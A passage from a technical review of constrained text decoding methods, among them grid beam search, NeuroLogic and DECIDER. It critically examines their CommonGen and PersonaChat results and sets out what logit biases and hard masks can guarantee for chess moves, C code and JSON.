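| Four phrases, each in a given sentence | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Four phrases in a given order | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Two phrases in given sentences of given lengths | 15.0% | 78.8% |
| The same, with either the length or the number of common words fixed | 18.7% | 64.7% |

The trackers helped most where the model would otherwise have had to count. For required words, adding trackers mattered less than letting them accept inflected forms. In the task that DECIDER also uses, the smaller T5 covered 92.7% of the target words without trackers, 94.6% with trackers that accepted only the exact form, and 99.5% with trackers that accepted any inflection. The reason is probably the same as with "orange". If a training sentence uses "ran" for the target "run", a strict tracker still marks the word as missing at the end of a good sentence.

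The trackers don't guarantee that the model will meet every condition. Wang and colleagues put the chance of an unmet condition at under 1%, which is consistent with the 99.5% result but not with the stories, where between 2% and 35% failed.

### Grid beam search

A program can also change which partial sentences the search keeps, without changing the model's calculations. Ordinary beam search ranks partial sentences by probability, so if adding a required word makes one awkward, the search usually drops it before later words can make the required word fit.

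Grid beam search, which Hokamp and Liu introduced in 2017, protects it by comparing partial sentences only with others that have made the same progress. The method keeps one beam for each number of required tokens written so far. For "students", "enjoy" and "classroom", assuming one token each, there are four beams, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 targets. The program fills the beam for two targets like this:

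1. It takes the partial sentences that already had two targets and extends them with words the model considers likely.
2. It takes the partial sentences that had one target and appends each missing target, however unlikely.
3. It keeps the most probable results from both steps.

Once a partial sentence begins a target of several tokens, it must complete that target before any other token can be added. The final output comes from the beam for three targets, so it contains all three.

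With b places per beam and C required tokens, the model has to process up to (C + 1)·b partial sentences at each step. Wang and colleagues used the method only with the smaller of their two models because of its memory needs. It covered every target in their test, but the sentences resembled the human-written ones much less than the same model's sentences did without it. One likely reason is that "Students enjoy classroom" reaches the last beam after three words, when it has no competition there. "The students enjoy learning in the classroom" arrives four words later, when its probability is a product of seven factors, and has to displace continuations of the bad start.

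Counting targets also treats them as interchangeable. A partial sentence with "students" and "enjoy" competes in the same beam as one with "students" and "classroom", so hard words tend to be left for the end. Constrained beam search, also from 2017, avoids this with a separate beam for every combination of targets, but four targets already require 16 beams. Dynamic beam allocation, from 2018, instead saves computation by dividing one beam of fixed size among the possible counts. With 20 places and four one-token targets, each count would get about four places.

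### NeuroLogic Decoding

NeuroLogic Decoding, which Lu, West and colleagues presented in 2021, keeps the fixed beam and accepts logical conditions in place of a plain list. The user writes the rule as a series of clauses joined by "and". Each clause lists alternatives joined by "or", and an alternative may be negative:

(student ∨ students) ∧ (enjoy ∨ enjoys ∨ enjoyed) ∧ (classroom ∨ classrooms) ∧ ¬camping

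The rule here describes the finished text, whereas DECIDER's rule tests whether a candidate word x is worth encouraging. This rule has no variable, so it covers "learning" only if the user writes that word into a clause.

At every step, each clause is in one of four states for each partial sentence:

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfied, may still change | "classroom" hasn't appeared |
| Satisfied for good | "classroom" has appeared |
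| Satisfied, may still change | "camping" hasn't appeared |
| Violated for good | "camping" has appeared |

The program uses these states to choose the next set of partial sentences. Take a beam with three places and these candidates, with invented log-probabilities for the whole text so far:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Targets present |
|---|---|---|
| The students are learning | −4.0 | students |
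| The students enjoy camping | −4.4 | students, enjoy |
| The students enjoy playing | −4.6 | students, enjoy |
| The students enjoy learning | −5.1 | students, enjoy |
| The students enjoy classroom | −9.8 | students, enjoy, classroom |

Ordinary beam search would keep the first three. NeuroLogic starts by **pruning** the candidates. It discards any that have permanently violated a clause, here the one with "camping", and any that rank below user-set limits for probability or number of satisfied clauses. Suppose "The students enjoy classroom" falls below the probability limit.

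The program then **groups** candidates that have permanently satisfied the same clauses. "The students are learning" forms one group, and the sentences with "playing" and "learning" form another. Grouping by which clauses are satisfied prevents easy targets from crowding out hard ones, which can happen in grid beam search.

The program **selects** candidates by ranking them within each group, then going round the groups and taking the best remaining candidate from each until the beam is full. It ranks them by log-probability plus a bonus for a partly written target. If "swimming pool" is required, a text that ends in "swimming" gets half the bonus. In the example, the program takes "The students are learning" and "The students enjoy playing" in the first round and "The students enjoy learning" in the second. With a looser limit on probability, "The students enjoy classroom" would have formed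 a third group and taken the last place in the beam.

When generation ends, NeuroLogic returns the sentence with the most satisfied clauses and uses the score to break ties. That sentence may be missing a target, but the method doesn't have to produce nonsense to include them all. In Wang and colleagues' test with the larger T5, NeuroLogic covered 99% of the targets with hardly any loss of similarity to human sentences.

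In the example, "learning" makes "classroom" more likely to follow than "playing" does, yet NeuroLogic ranks it lower because both sentences have satisfied the same clauses and "playing" is more probable. NeuroLogic A*esque, a successor from 2022, corrects this by having the model continue each candidate for a few tokens and adding a bonus based on how probable a missing target becomes along the way. If "learning" usually leads to "in the classroom", its score goes up before "classroom" appears. *DeAL* (2025) also treats generation as a search with estimates of this kind and applies it to keywords, length and goals such as harmlessness.

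### Reserved places in DECIDER's beam

DECIDER addresses the same gap with its rule, which favours "learning" because ConceptNet links it to "classroom". This needs no extra runs of the model, but it relies on a general association, whereas A*esque tests what the model would write next.

The rule is a poor way to bring in "classroom" itself, because the scaled boost is smaller when the word is less probable. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the beam's b places, giving k to the best candidates under the shifted probabilities, whatever the word, and the other b − k to the best candidates among the target words. For sentences, k is 16 and b is 20, which leaves four places for target words. For conversation, k is 8 and b is 10.

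In the reserved places, a target word competes only with other targets. "Classroom" can therefore get a place even though the boost has left it at 0.006, provided no other missing target scores higher. With the candidates above, "The students enjoy learning" would have the advantage in the open places, but "The students enjoy classroom" could still take a reserved one.

The protection seems to last for only one step. If the next word is not a target, the continuation of "The students enjoy classroom" has to compete for an open place. It will almost certainly drop out, because it starts 4.7 behind "The students enjoy learning" in log-probability, which makes it about 110 times less likely. If such a sentence got past the pruning, NeuroLogic would protect it for as long as it belonged to a group of its own.

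This short protection is probably an advantage when the required word doesn't fit yet, as with "classroom" right after "enjoy". The program can try "classroom" again at every step, and the bad attempts disappear quickly. After "The students enjoy learning in the", the model might give "classroom" a probability of 0.1. The partial sentence then loses little by adding the word and can hold an open place at the next step. The boost for related words leads the sentence to a position where the target fits, and the reserved places make sure that the search tries it there.

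Neither method helps with a word that never becomes likely. A target such as "kayaker" in a sentence about a classroom gets no useful boost, and each attempt to insert it lasts one step. Xu and colleagues describe the division in a single sentence and do not specify whether targets already in the text can take reserved places, which would waste those places on repetitions, or how the program treats a target of several tokens.

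No reported run removes the reserved places, so their contribution is hard to isolate. When Xu and colleagues stopped the rule from affecting the next-token probabilities, coverage fell to 69.1%, so the reserved places did not guarantee the required words without that influence. But ordinary beam search covered only 8.2%, and a large part of the difference may come from the reserved places and attention to the stored target words.

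## What the experiments on DECIDER found

Xu and colleagues tested DECIDER on the two tasks they wrote rules for, and it beat the competing methods on almost every measure. But its lead in getting required words into a sentence is tiny. There is stronger evidence that it writes fuller sentences, though not as strong as it looks from the scores.

### Sentences with required words

The first task comes from *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that draws on image captions and crowdsourced sentences. The model must write a sentence that describes an ordinary scene and contains the required words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". The test set has 1,497 word lists, averaging four words each.

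Xu and colleagues compared methods for steering GPT-2-large. They measured coverage (the percentage of target words that appear in the output) and the output's similarity to human-written sentences. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the human sentences. ROUGE is closer to measuring how much of the human text the output reproduces, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the sentences describe.

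| Method | BLEU | ROUGE | SPICE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 19.56 | 1.54 | 7.21 | 8.2% |
| PPLM | 4.23 | 21.35 | 14.33 | 19.1% |
| AttnM | 26.80 | 39.32 | 23.94 | 81.9% |
| Keyword2Text | 16.37 | 33.34 | 21.46 | 84.5% |
| Grid beam search | 17.86 | 37.04 | 26.16 | 96.3% |
| Constrained beam search | 20.47 | 37.83 | 27.17 | 96.5% |
| NeuroLogic | 24.53 | 41.84 | 27.53 | 96.7% |
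| DECIDER | 27.03 | 43.14 | 28.52 | 97.1% |

Plain beam search seems to have run without being given the target words, so its 8.2% is roughly how often GPT-2-large happens to use them. Papay and Klinger (2026) call this set-up "constraint-blind" in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. In the usual form of the task, the prompt lists the words, and beam search can then do far better. In Dong and colleagues' AttnM experiments, it covered 79.6% with the list and a further-trained GPT-2-large. The jump from 8.2% to 97.1% is therefore weak evidence about the rule, and the fair comparison is with the other methods that are given the words.

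(Plain beam search's BLEU score is hard to reconcile with its ROUGE score, since both count overlap with human sentences. One of the two is probably wrong or on a different scale.)

DECIDER's coverage is 0.4 points higher than NeuroLogic's, a difference of about 24 words out of the roughly 6,050 target words in the test set. Xu and colleagues give no margin of error, but if each word is treated as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so chance could easily produce this gap. DECIDER's lead over NeuroLogic is clearer on BLEU, at 2.5 points. AttnM comes within 0.23 points of DECIDER on BLEU, but it uses a further-trained model.

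Grid and constrained beam search miss about 3.5% of the target words here, which raises doubt about the measurement. Both methods return only sentences that contain every target word, provided the search runs to completion, and grid beam search did cover them all in Wang and colleagues' test. Some searches may have reached a length limit, or the scoring program may have failed to recognise words that were present.

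Scoring programs do make such mistakes. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested C BART, a model specially trained for keywords. Its texts contained every keyword in its exact form, yet it scored only 98.9% on a check that reduced words to their dictionary forms. With errors of that size, a lead of 0.4 points could depend on which word forms a method produces.

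Coverage also measures the share of required words that appear, not the share of sentences that contain all of them. If DECIDER misses 2.9% of the required words, between 3% and 12% of its sentences lack at least one, depending on how the missing words are spread across sentences. If they are spread at random, about 11% do.

### Fuller sentences

Xu and colleagues base their case for DECIDER more on how its text reads than on coverage. They argue that earlier methods insert the target words as soon as they can, while people build a scene around them. Given "bike", "ride", "sidewalk" and "wheel", NeuroLogic wrote "A woman rides a wheeled bike on a sidewalk", though people rarely mention that a bike has wheels. DECIDER wrote that police said a man was "hit by the wheel of a car" while riding a bike on the sidewalk.

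That sentence gives the wheel a reason to be there. But it uses 21 words, compared with nine in NeuroLogic's, sounds like a news report, and describes an accident although the task calls for an ordinary scene. In the human version, a man on a bike carefully keeps his wheel off the sidewalk.

Three annotators rated 100 examples on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Method | Quality | Common sense | Informativeness |
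|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword2Text | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.92 |
| NeuroLogic | 2.16 | 2.30 | 1.68 |
| DECIDER | 2.21 | 2.33 | 2.21 |

DECIDER's advantage over NeuroLogic is almost entirely in informativeness. The scale's definition favours DECIDER, because a sentence scores 1 if it focuses only on the given words and 3 if it adds information that creates a richer, believable scene.

The result is still informative because annotators could give a 2 for extras that the scene didn't need, and Keyword2Text, which also promotes related words, scored only 1.92. So the rule adds the kind of detail that Xu and colleagues wanted, though part of the gain may come from longer sentences. The quality ratings give little evidence that readers find the text better written.

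### Replies that fit a persona

The conversation task uses PersonaChat, a benchmark of dialogues between people who each play a persona. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 of its dialogues and two base models: DialoGPT-large, which was trained on Reddit conversations but not on this task, and P²BOT, which was trained on PersonaChat. For DialoGPT, they also used a version of the benchmark with reworded persona profiles, which makes copying words from the profiles less useful.

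Their main measure of control is a consistency score, C²:

C²(y) = NLI(y, p₁) + NLI(y, p₂) + …

Here y is the reply, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the profile sentences of both speakers. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its value is 1 if the reply supports the profile sentence, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The judge is a language model that had trained on pairs of dialogue sentences and reached an accuracy of 88.2% on its own test. The average scores were:

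| Method | DialoGPT | DialoGPT, reworded profiles | P²BOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| PPLM | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| AttnM | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| NeuroLogic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| DECIDER | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

DECIDER's score of 0.66 means that, for every three replies, it supports about two more profile sentences than it contradicts. Its lead is larger here than in the sentence task, and its replies also resemble the human ones more closely. With the original profiles, every other steering method lowered BLEU below that of plain beam search, while DECIDER raised it from 15.78 to 16.59 for DialoGPT and from 16.35 to 17.01 for P²BOT.

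Linked words ought to help most when the profiles are reworded. DECIDER's lead over NeuroLogic did grow there, but only from 0.12 to 0.14.

Steering still helped P²BOT, which had been trained on the task, raising its C² by 0.23, compared with 0.34 for DialoGPT. But training did more than steering to make the replies resemble human ones. On F1, which measures word overlap with the human reply, P²BOT scored 14.55 without steering, while DialoGPT scored 10.77 with DECIDER.

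C² adds up the judgements for both speakers' profiles, so two sentences from the speaker's own profile count as much as one from each. A reply can therefore score high without addressing the interests of both speakers, although Xu and colleagues take a high C² to show that it does. In one example, the persona is a graduate student who walks dogs for a living, and the other speaker has just mentioned a love of reading. NeuroLogic's reply, "I am a dog walker, but I am also a graduate student", could earn 2 points while ignoring the other speaker. DECIDER's reply, "I play with my dog, but I also like reading", takes up the shared interest, but a C² score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

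The judge is also wrong about once in every eight or nine comparisons. With four profile sentences per speaker, that is about one error per reply. Random errors largely average out over 1,000 dialogues, but a consistent bias would not. For instance, if the judge tends to mistake a shared keyword for agreement, it will favour methods that insert keywords. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a large error by an automatic judge in another kind of test. When answers had to follow ten instructions at once, a language model acting as judge put the success rate at 65.7%, while a program that checked the instructions put it at 21.3%.

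Three annotators also rated replies for 150 PersonaChat examples, again from 1 to 3:

| Method | Quality | Consistency with persona | Coherence with other speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 2.22 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.95 |
| DECIDER | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.28 |

NeuroLogic scored 0.02 higher than DECIDER on consistency with the persona. The difference is too small to matter, but it means that people did not see DECIDER as more faithful to its persona. They did find that DECIDER's replies paid more attention to the other speaker. NeuroLogic scored below even plain beam search on this measure, which supports the complaint that forcing in persona keywords makes a chatbot self-centred. As with informativeness, the replies rated highest for coherence do what the rule encourages, which in this case is finding common interests.

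All the PersonaChat scores come from the benchmark's development set, which researchers normally use to choose settings. Xu and colleagues used different strengths and beam divisions for the two tasks and don't explain how they chose them. If they picked the values that scored best on these dialogues, the results overstate how well DECIDER would do on new ones. The rules may also make the results look better than they should, since they wrote one for each task with its demands in mind.

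### Switching the rule off, one place at a time

To find out which of the three interventions matter, Xu and colleagues set the truth vector to zero in each place. They also replaced the weighted ConceptNet links with links worth either 0 or 1:

| Version | CommonGen coverage | CommonGen ROUGE | PersonaChat C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.1% | 43.14 | 0.66 |
| Earlier-token attention shift removed | 94.5% | 40.21 | 0.59 |
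| Target attention shift removed | 89.2% | 38.11 | 0.53 |
| Next-word shift removed | 69.1% | 29.33 | 0.48 |
| Complete, with 0/1 links | 88.1% | 38.33 | 0.52 |

Xu and colleagues say they removed the shifts "one by one", which could mean that they removed each shift either from the complete system or from the version in the row above.

If each shift was removed separately, with the other two left in place, removing the next-word shift lowers coverage by 28 points, compared with 7.9 for the target attention shift and 2.6 for the earlier-token shift. Removing the next-word shift also has the largest effect in conversation, where it lowers C² by 0.18, compared with 0.13 and 0.07 for the other two.

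If the removals are cumulative, the version with 69.1% coverage doesn't use the rule at all. Most of the rise from plain beam search's 8.2% would then come from attention to the stored target words and the reserved places in the beam. The rule would add the last 28 percentage points, 2.6 by shifting attention over earlier tokens, 5.3 by shifting attention over the target words and 20.1 by shifting next-word probabilities. In the conversation experiments, the three shifts would contribute almost equally, at 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05.

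There is some evidence for each reading. Xu and colleagues say in their discussion that removing the next-word shift does the most damage, which would be an odd remark if the other two were already off. But the scores fall in the same order on all eight measures across the two tasks, as cumulative removal would tend to produce. On either reading, the next-word shift matters most for required words, but the readings differ on how much attention contributes to conversation.

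In the last row of the table, DECIDER with 0/1 links covers fewer words than NeuroLogic and scores lower on ROUGE. Giving a neighbour such as "learning" the same score as "classroom" evidently steers the system away from the target. Related words help only if the rule scores them lower than the words that must appear.

An obvious further test is a rule with no links, which would reward only the missing target words, but Xu and colleagues report no scores for one. Without that test, we can't tell how much of DECIDER's success comes from the knowledge graph. Keyword2Text's gain from boosting similar words suggests that related words help, but that method used a different formula and was tested on a different task.

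ConceptNet may also suit these benchmarks unusually well, since the CommonGen task is to describe everyday scenes. A rule about contract law or chemistry would need links that a general graph may lack, and neither experiment included such a rule.

### Later decoders

No independent team seems to have repeated the DECIDER experiments, but Lorandi and Belz tested 12 similar systems on shared data with shared measures. They could compare eight of the results, for control of sentiment or topic, with those in the original papers. Five were lower than published, and one system's score fell from 95.4% to 50.5%. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Some of the change comes from how the scores were measured, because Lorandi and Belz replaced each paper's single automatic classifier with an average of three. Even so, the results are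 a reason not to give much weight to small differences between methods.

DECIDER's 97.1% coverage on CommonGen is no longer close to the best. A*esque, NeuroLogic's successor, is missing from DECIDER's comparison although it came out two years earlier. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists its coverage as 98.8%, with a base model trained on the task, and reports 100% for two methods that estimate whether the finished sentence will contain the required words. These two methods also steer GPT-2-large, and the better one has a BLEU score equivalent to 32.1, compared with DECIDER's 27.03. The base models were trained differently, so this doesn't prove that the method beats DECIDER on equal terms.

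Grid beam search has improved too. Papay and Klinger confirmed on CommonGen that it tends to leave rare words until last. Adding an estimate of how hard the missing words would be to include weakened this tendency and made the sentences more probable under the model, typically by a factor of more than 2.7. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but left the required words out of its prompt to isolate the effect of the search.

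### Simply asking a newer model

The experiments on DECIDER used only older models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Models with this training have much less trouble including a few required words. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 included 99.33% of the required words in its test when simply asked to.

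CommonGen itself was somewhat harder. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) gave 36 chat models 192 of CommonGen's four-word lists, in every possible order and with six different prompts. With a plain request, coverage works out at 93.6% for GPT-4o, 96.1% for Llama-3.1-405B and 68.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

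DECIDER's 97.1% is higher than all of these figures, but it probably measures something different. Sakai and colleagues describe coverage as a percentage of words, but their figure for how often complete sentences keep the requested order matches their table only if coverage is the share of sentences with all four words. By that stricter standard, DECIDER would score about 89% if its misses fall at random, below both GPT-4o and the largest Llama. This comparison is rough because the test lists are not identical. Human writers score 99% on the strict measure, according to Ai2's *CommonGen-Lite*, a smaller version of the benchmark.

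The kind of word also matters. Across the 36 models, Sakai and colleagues found that lists of four nouns led to complete sentences about 91% of the time, while lists of four verbs did so only 37% of the time.

Models can now handle far longer lists. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. The strongest remained nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, but even the best included only 68% of a list of 500. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found similar results for three of the original models. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list to as many as 10,000.

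GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when lists reached around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the words on a list of 5,000. On the longest lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the report was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up its whole text allowance on reasoning before it wrote any of the report. The test counted only the exact form of a word, which is stricter than CommonGen's rule, but a long report also has many more places for a word than one sentence does.

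The best current models therefore don't need a rule checker just to include a short list of required words. The case for adding one is stronger for smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which left nearly a third of its sentences incomplete and whose attention and logits anyone can modify. Small models can also make more mistakes when there are many rules. When Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace certain words with others throughout a text, its accuracy dropped below 95% once there were more than about 38 replacement rules. A program that looks up the rules is as accurate with 1,000 rules as with ten.

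Decoding researchers still use the old combination of CommonGen and GPT-2-large, as *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) does. This makes methods easier to compare but doesn't show whether they add anything to a good prompt. No published study appears to have tested DECIDER on a model that follows instructions and already has the required words in its prompt. Such a test would need at least three versions: the prompt alone, the prompt with a rule for the target words only, and the prompt with a rule that also favours linked words. The count of complete sentences would show whether the checker still helps, and readers who don't know which version produced each text could judge whether the linked words improve it.

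## What a nudge or a ban at each step can guarantee

DECIDER's 97.1% coverage is an average over a test set, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any single sentence. Someone who writes a rule might want a guarantee that a forbidden token never appears, that every required word does appear, or that the text means what they intended. Checking individual words can't guarantee the meaning. Forbidden tokens are the easiest case, because a program can catch each one when the model would choose it. Required words are harder to check this way, because a word that is missing so far may still appear later in the sentence.

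### A small risk at every step

Suppose that the forbidden tokens have a total probability of v at some step, and that a program adds a constant bias λ to the logit of every other token. This multiplies the weight of the acceptable tokens by exp(λ) and leaves the forbidden ones alone. After division by the new total, the probability of a violation is

new v = v / (v + (1 − v)·exp(λ))

With v = 0.01 and λ = 5, the risk at each step falls nearly 150-fold, to about 0.00007. But the risk accumulates over a text. If each step carries a risk r, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At 500 tokens, about 3.3% of texts still contain a forbidden token, compared with 99.3% without the bias.

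The 3.3% is an upper limit as long as v stays at or below 0.01 at every step, whatever the model has written so far. Solving the formula for the bias gives about 8.5 for a one-in-a-thousand risk over the whole text, and 15.4 for one in a million. Only a hard mask brings the risk to exactly zero, but at λ = 100, the maximum on OpenAI's scale, the odds change by a factor of about 10⁴³, so the remaining risk is negligible in practice.

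The guarantee depends on a limit on v that the rule-writer seldom knows. Suppose the rule forbids the word "Paris" and the text so far is "The capital of France is". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, a bias of 5 still leaves it at 0.40, and this one step adds more to the risk of breaking the rule than the other 499 together.

When the risk of a forbidden token is modest, a program can check the finished text and start again if it finds one. If 3.3% of texts fail, this takes 1.03 attempts on average, and no text that passes contains a forbidden token.

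### Why DECIDER's boost has no such bound

The risk after a constant bias depends only on v and λ. DECIDER scales its boost by each word's probability, so the risk also depends on how the model divides its probability among the acceptable words. Suppose 1,000 acceptable words each have a probability of 0.0005, for a total of 50%, and forbidden words have the other 50%. With α = 24, each acceptable word gets a boost of 0.012, which raises their total probability to about 50.3%. A constant bias of 5 would have raised it to 99.3%.

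If a single acceptable word held the whole 50%, its boost would be 12 and its new probability 99.9994%. The same α and v can therefore give almost no protection or almost complete protection. Raising α does not solve this, for the same reason as with attention weights. A value large enough to lift words with probability 0.0005 would give more likely words an enormous boost.

The provable guarantees are much weaker. With hard truth values, the risk of a violation at a given step never rises, because forbidden words keep their weight while all others gain weight. And if the most likely acceptable word has probability m, the odds of a violation fall by a factor of at most exp(α·m).

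Even when the boost suppresses a forbidden word, it may also skew the choice among acceptable words. A ban written as a DECIDER rule would be "x is not on the list". Nearly every word satisfies that rule, so the boost would again favour the most likely acceptable word at the expense of the others.

Changing attention gives no bound on the output, because extra weight on an earlier token can raise or lower a forbidden word's logit. Removing attention does not help either, because a model that learned the word "camping" in training can write it without attending to any earlier word about camping.

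A hard mask on attention can guarantee that a token in the input has no effect on the rest of the text, provided no later position may attend to that token in any head or layer. This could hide a password in the prompt from the model, but the model could still guess the password and write it.

### Always taking the likeliest word

Under greedy decoding, the model writes a forbidden token only if that token still has the highest logit after steering. With a constant bias of 5, the forbidden token must start out more than 148 times as likely as the most likely acceptable token. If no forbidden token ever exceeds that ratio, the text contains none, however long it gets. Otherwise, the same prompt produces the same violation every time.

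Greedy decoding can also be worse than sampling. If the 1,000 acceptable words again have a probability of 0.0005 each and one forbidden word has the remaining 0.5, sampling picks the forbidden word only 0.7% of the time after a bias of 5. Greedy decoding always picks it, because each acceptable word is even less likely.

If the decoder always picks the highest-scoring word, DECIDER's boost gives a conditional guarantee, which it can't give under sampling. With α = 24 and a truth value of 1, an acceptable word with a probability of at least 0.095 scores higher than any forbidden word. At a probability of 0.095, the boost is 2.28 logits, while a rival with all the remaining probability is only 2.25 ahead. But DECIDER uses beam search, which compares partial sentences, so a forbidden word can remain despite a bias of 5 if the words around it make the sentence roughly 150 times as probable.

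### What a hard mask guarantees

A hard mask works with any sampling method, at any output length, and however strongly the model favours a forbidden token. If the list of forbidden tokens is fixed, the mask guarantees that none of them will appear, provided at least one allowed token remains.

DECIDER's checker could supply such a mask by blocking every word with a truth value of 0, but its existing rules would block too much. The sentence rule gives 0 to words such as "the" and "in" only because they are unrelated to the targets. These rules identify helpful words, so a mask would need different rules that specify which words are allowed.

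Most people also want to ban something larger than a token, such as a word, an illegal chess move or a program that divides by zero. The guarantee then requires a checker that evaluates unfinished text correctly and works with units that fit the model's tokens. Every permitted token also has to leave some valid way to finish, and generation has to continue until the text reaches a valid end.

Chess comes close to the ideal case. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, attached a chess program to nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The program tracks the board, lists the legal moves, and masks every token that cannot complete one of them. Each model played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish with the mask and 100 without it. Without the mask, 897 of the 900 games ended in an illegal move, after about five moves on average, and the models lost the other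 three before making one. With the mask, they made no illegal moves, but lost 898 games and drew two. The models had no room to reason before a move, so they may have played below their ability, but a mask that only enforces legality could not have made them play well.

Words and tokens don't always line up. Suppose a rule bans the word "camp". Blocking the token "camp" isn't enough if the model can also write "ca" and then "mp", and it also blocks "campus" if the vocabulary builds that word from "camp" and "us". A correct checker works with characters. It lets the model write "camp" and then blocks every token that would end the word there, such as one that begins with a space or a full stop. Ma and Hu describe how to handle such mismatches efficiently by computing in advance which tokens the checker can accept from each state.

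A mask that allows the right characters can still disturb the model if it leads to an unusual division into tokens. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) describes a task in which a model extracted facts from short texts as JSON, which dictates much of the punctuation. When the program ignored how the model usually divides that punctuation into tokens, the model in one case wrote "Just-Luc Moreau" for a person it otherwise called "Jean-Luc", although the output still had the right format.

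### Judging an unfinished program

A rule about what a computer program does is much harder to check before the program is finished than a rule of chess, which can be checked from the board alone. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that masks tokens while a model writes C code. Its rules exclude three errors: following a pointer that may be null, dividing by a number that may be zero, and using a variable before it has a value.

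Syntax alone can't catch these errors. The expression 16 / num is grammatical, but whether it is safe depends on what the earlier lines establish about num. For each candidate token, AGDecode puts placeholders where the program is unfinished and turns the rules of the programming language into logical constraints. An automatic solver then looks for a way to fill the placeholders that avoids all three errors. If there is none, the mask blocks the token.

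Maghera and colleagues prove that this permits exactly the right tokens if the solver always finds the answer. But solvers sometimes run out of time. When CodeLlama-13B wrote functions for 77 programming tasks, 22% to 25% of the checks reached the five-second limit. When a check times out, a program can reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but may block good code, or accept it and test the longer text later. The experiments used the second policy, so at any moment the text could contain an error that the solver had not yet found.

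Most of the timeouts came in the middle of an expression. If the model has just written the letter "i" inside an array index, the solver has to consider every expression that could begin with "i". By the end of the statement, only one is left. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking whole statements can work where checking every token is too slow. To do this, a system has to accept some tokens provisionally and delete them if the statement fails the check, which theirs could not yet do.

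The proof also covers only what the rules describe. AGDecode has no full model of how C uses memory, so it can't guarantee that a program is free of memory errors in general. People write the rules by hand, and Maghera and colleagues warn that mistakes are easy to make.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a text that has broken no rule so far but can no longer become valid. It arises when a checker detects only errors already made, or is wrong about what can still follow.

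Pointers caused many dead ends in the AGDecode tests. If the model began to write arr[0] without first checking that arr was not null, the mask blocked the bracket, and the model could still turn "arr" into a null check. With the other notation, \*arr, the asterisk was already in the text before the mask blocked anything. Only a pointer known to be safe may follow an asterisk, and the model got stuck in almost all of these cases.

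*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a constraint as reliable if, at every step, the text can still be completed into a valid one. The paper works with diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order. An earlier method for these models could let a model write "for (", leave a single empty position and then close the bracket, because the method assumed that a gap could hold any number of tokens. In C++, the brackets after "for" typically contain two semicolons, which don't fit in a single position.

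To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues have the model fill the gaps in ten different ways whenever it proposes a token. They accept the token if a grammar checker can extend at least one of the results to a valid program, which proves that the text is not at a dead end. The method sometimes rejects a good token, because all ten attempts can fail even when a valid program is still possible. On C++ texts with gaps that were known to be fillable, ten attempts were enough in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. After five rejections in a row, the method replaces the start of the text with the last version that passed.

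A program that reaches a dead end and can't go back has to stop or break its own rule. Some rules create a dead end before the first word. For example, no text can contain "classroom" but not the letters "class".

### Running out of room

The definition of a reliable constraint ignores the maximum length, and so do most masks. A text that could be completed at every step can therefore still end up invalid if it reaches the length limit before it is finished. With a limit of 256 tokens, Zhang and colleagues' method produced valid syntax on the first attempt in at least 99% of JSON outputs but only 91% to 93% of Java programs, mainly because Java needs more words for the same task.

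*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* illustrates the problem with a model that keeps opening braces in JSON. The mask allows each new brace because the model could close them all later, but they are still open when the text reaches the length limit. To prevent this, the program works backwards from the valid endings. For each number of remaining tokens, it marks the states from which the text can still reach a valid end, and the mask blocks every token that leads to any other state. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to request data in JSON, it produced a valid request about 95% of the time with an ordinary mask and every time with a mask that included the length limit. Generation was 8% slower with the ordinary mask than with no mask, and 10% slower with the length limit.

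Asadulaev uses a similar rule, which permits a token only if the shortest valid ending still fits. Under tight limits, all 90 JSON outputs were valid with the rule, compared with only 3 of 90 without it. For formats that can contain copies of themselves, such as a tree of nodes, the rule helped in most cases but failed in 7 of 61.

The valid outputs were not always useful. One task was to extract the details of a conference, and every version had the correct format. With 320 tokens, the model listed three attendees. With 48, it listed one person, called "Dr.", and with 32 it left the venue, the city and the list of attendees empty.

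### Why banning the end doesn't produce the word

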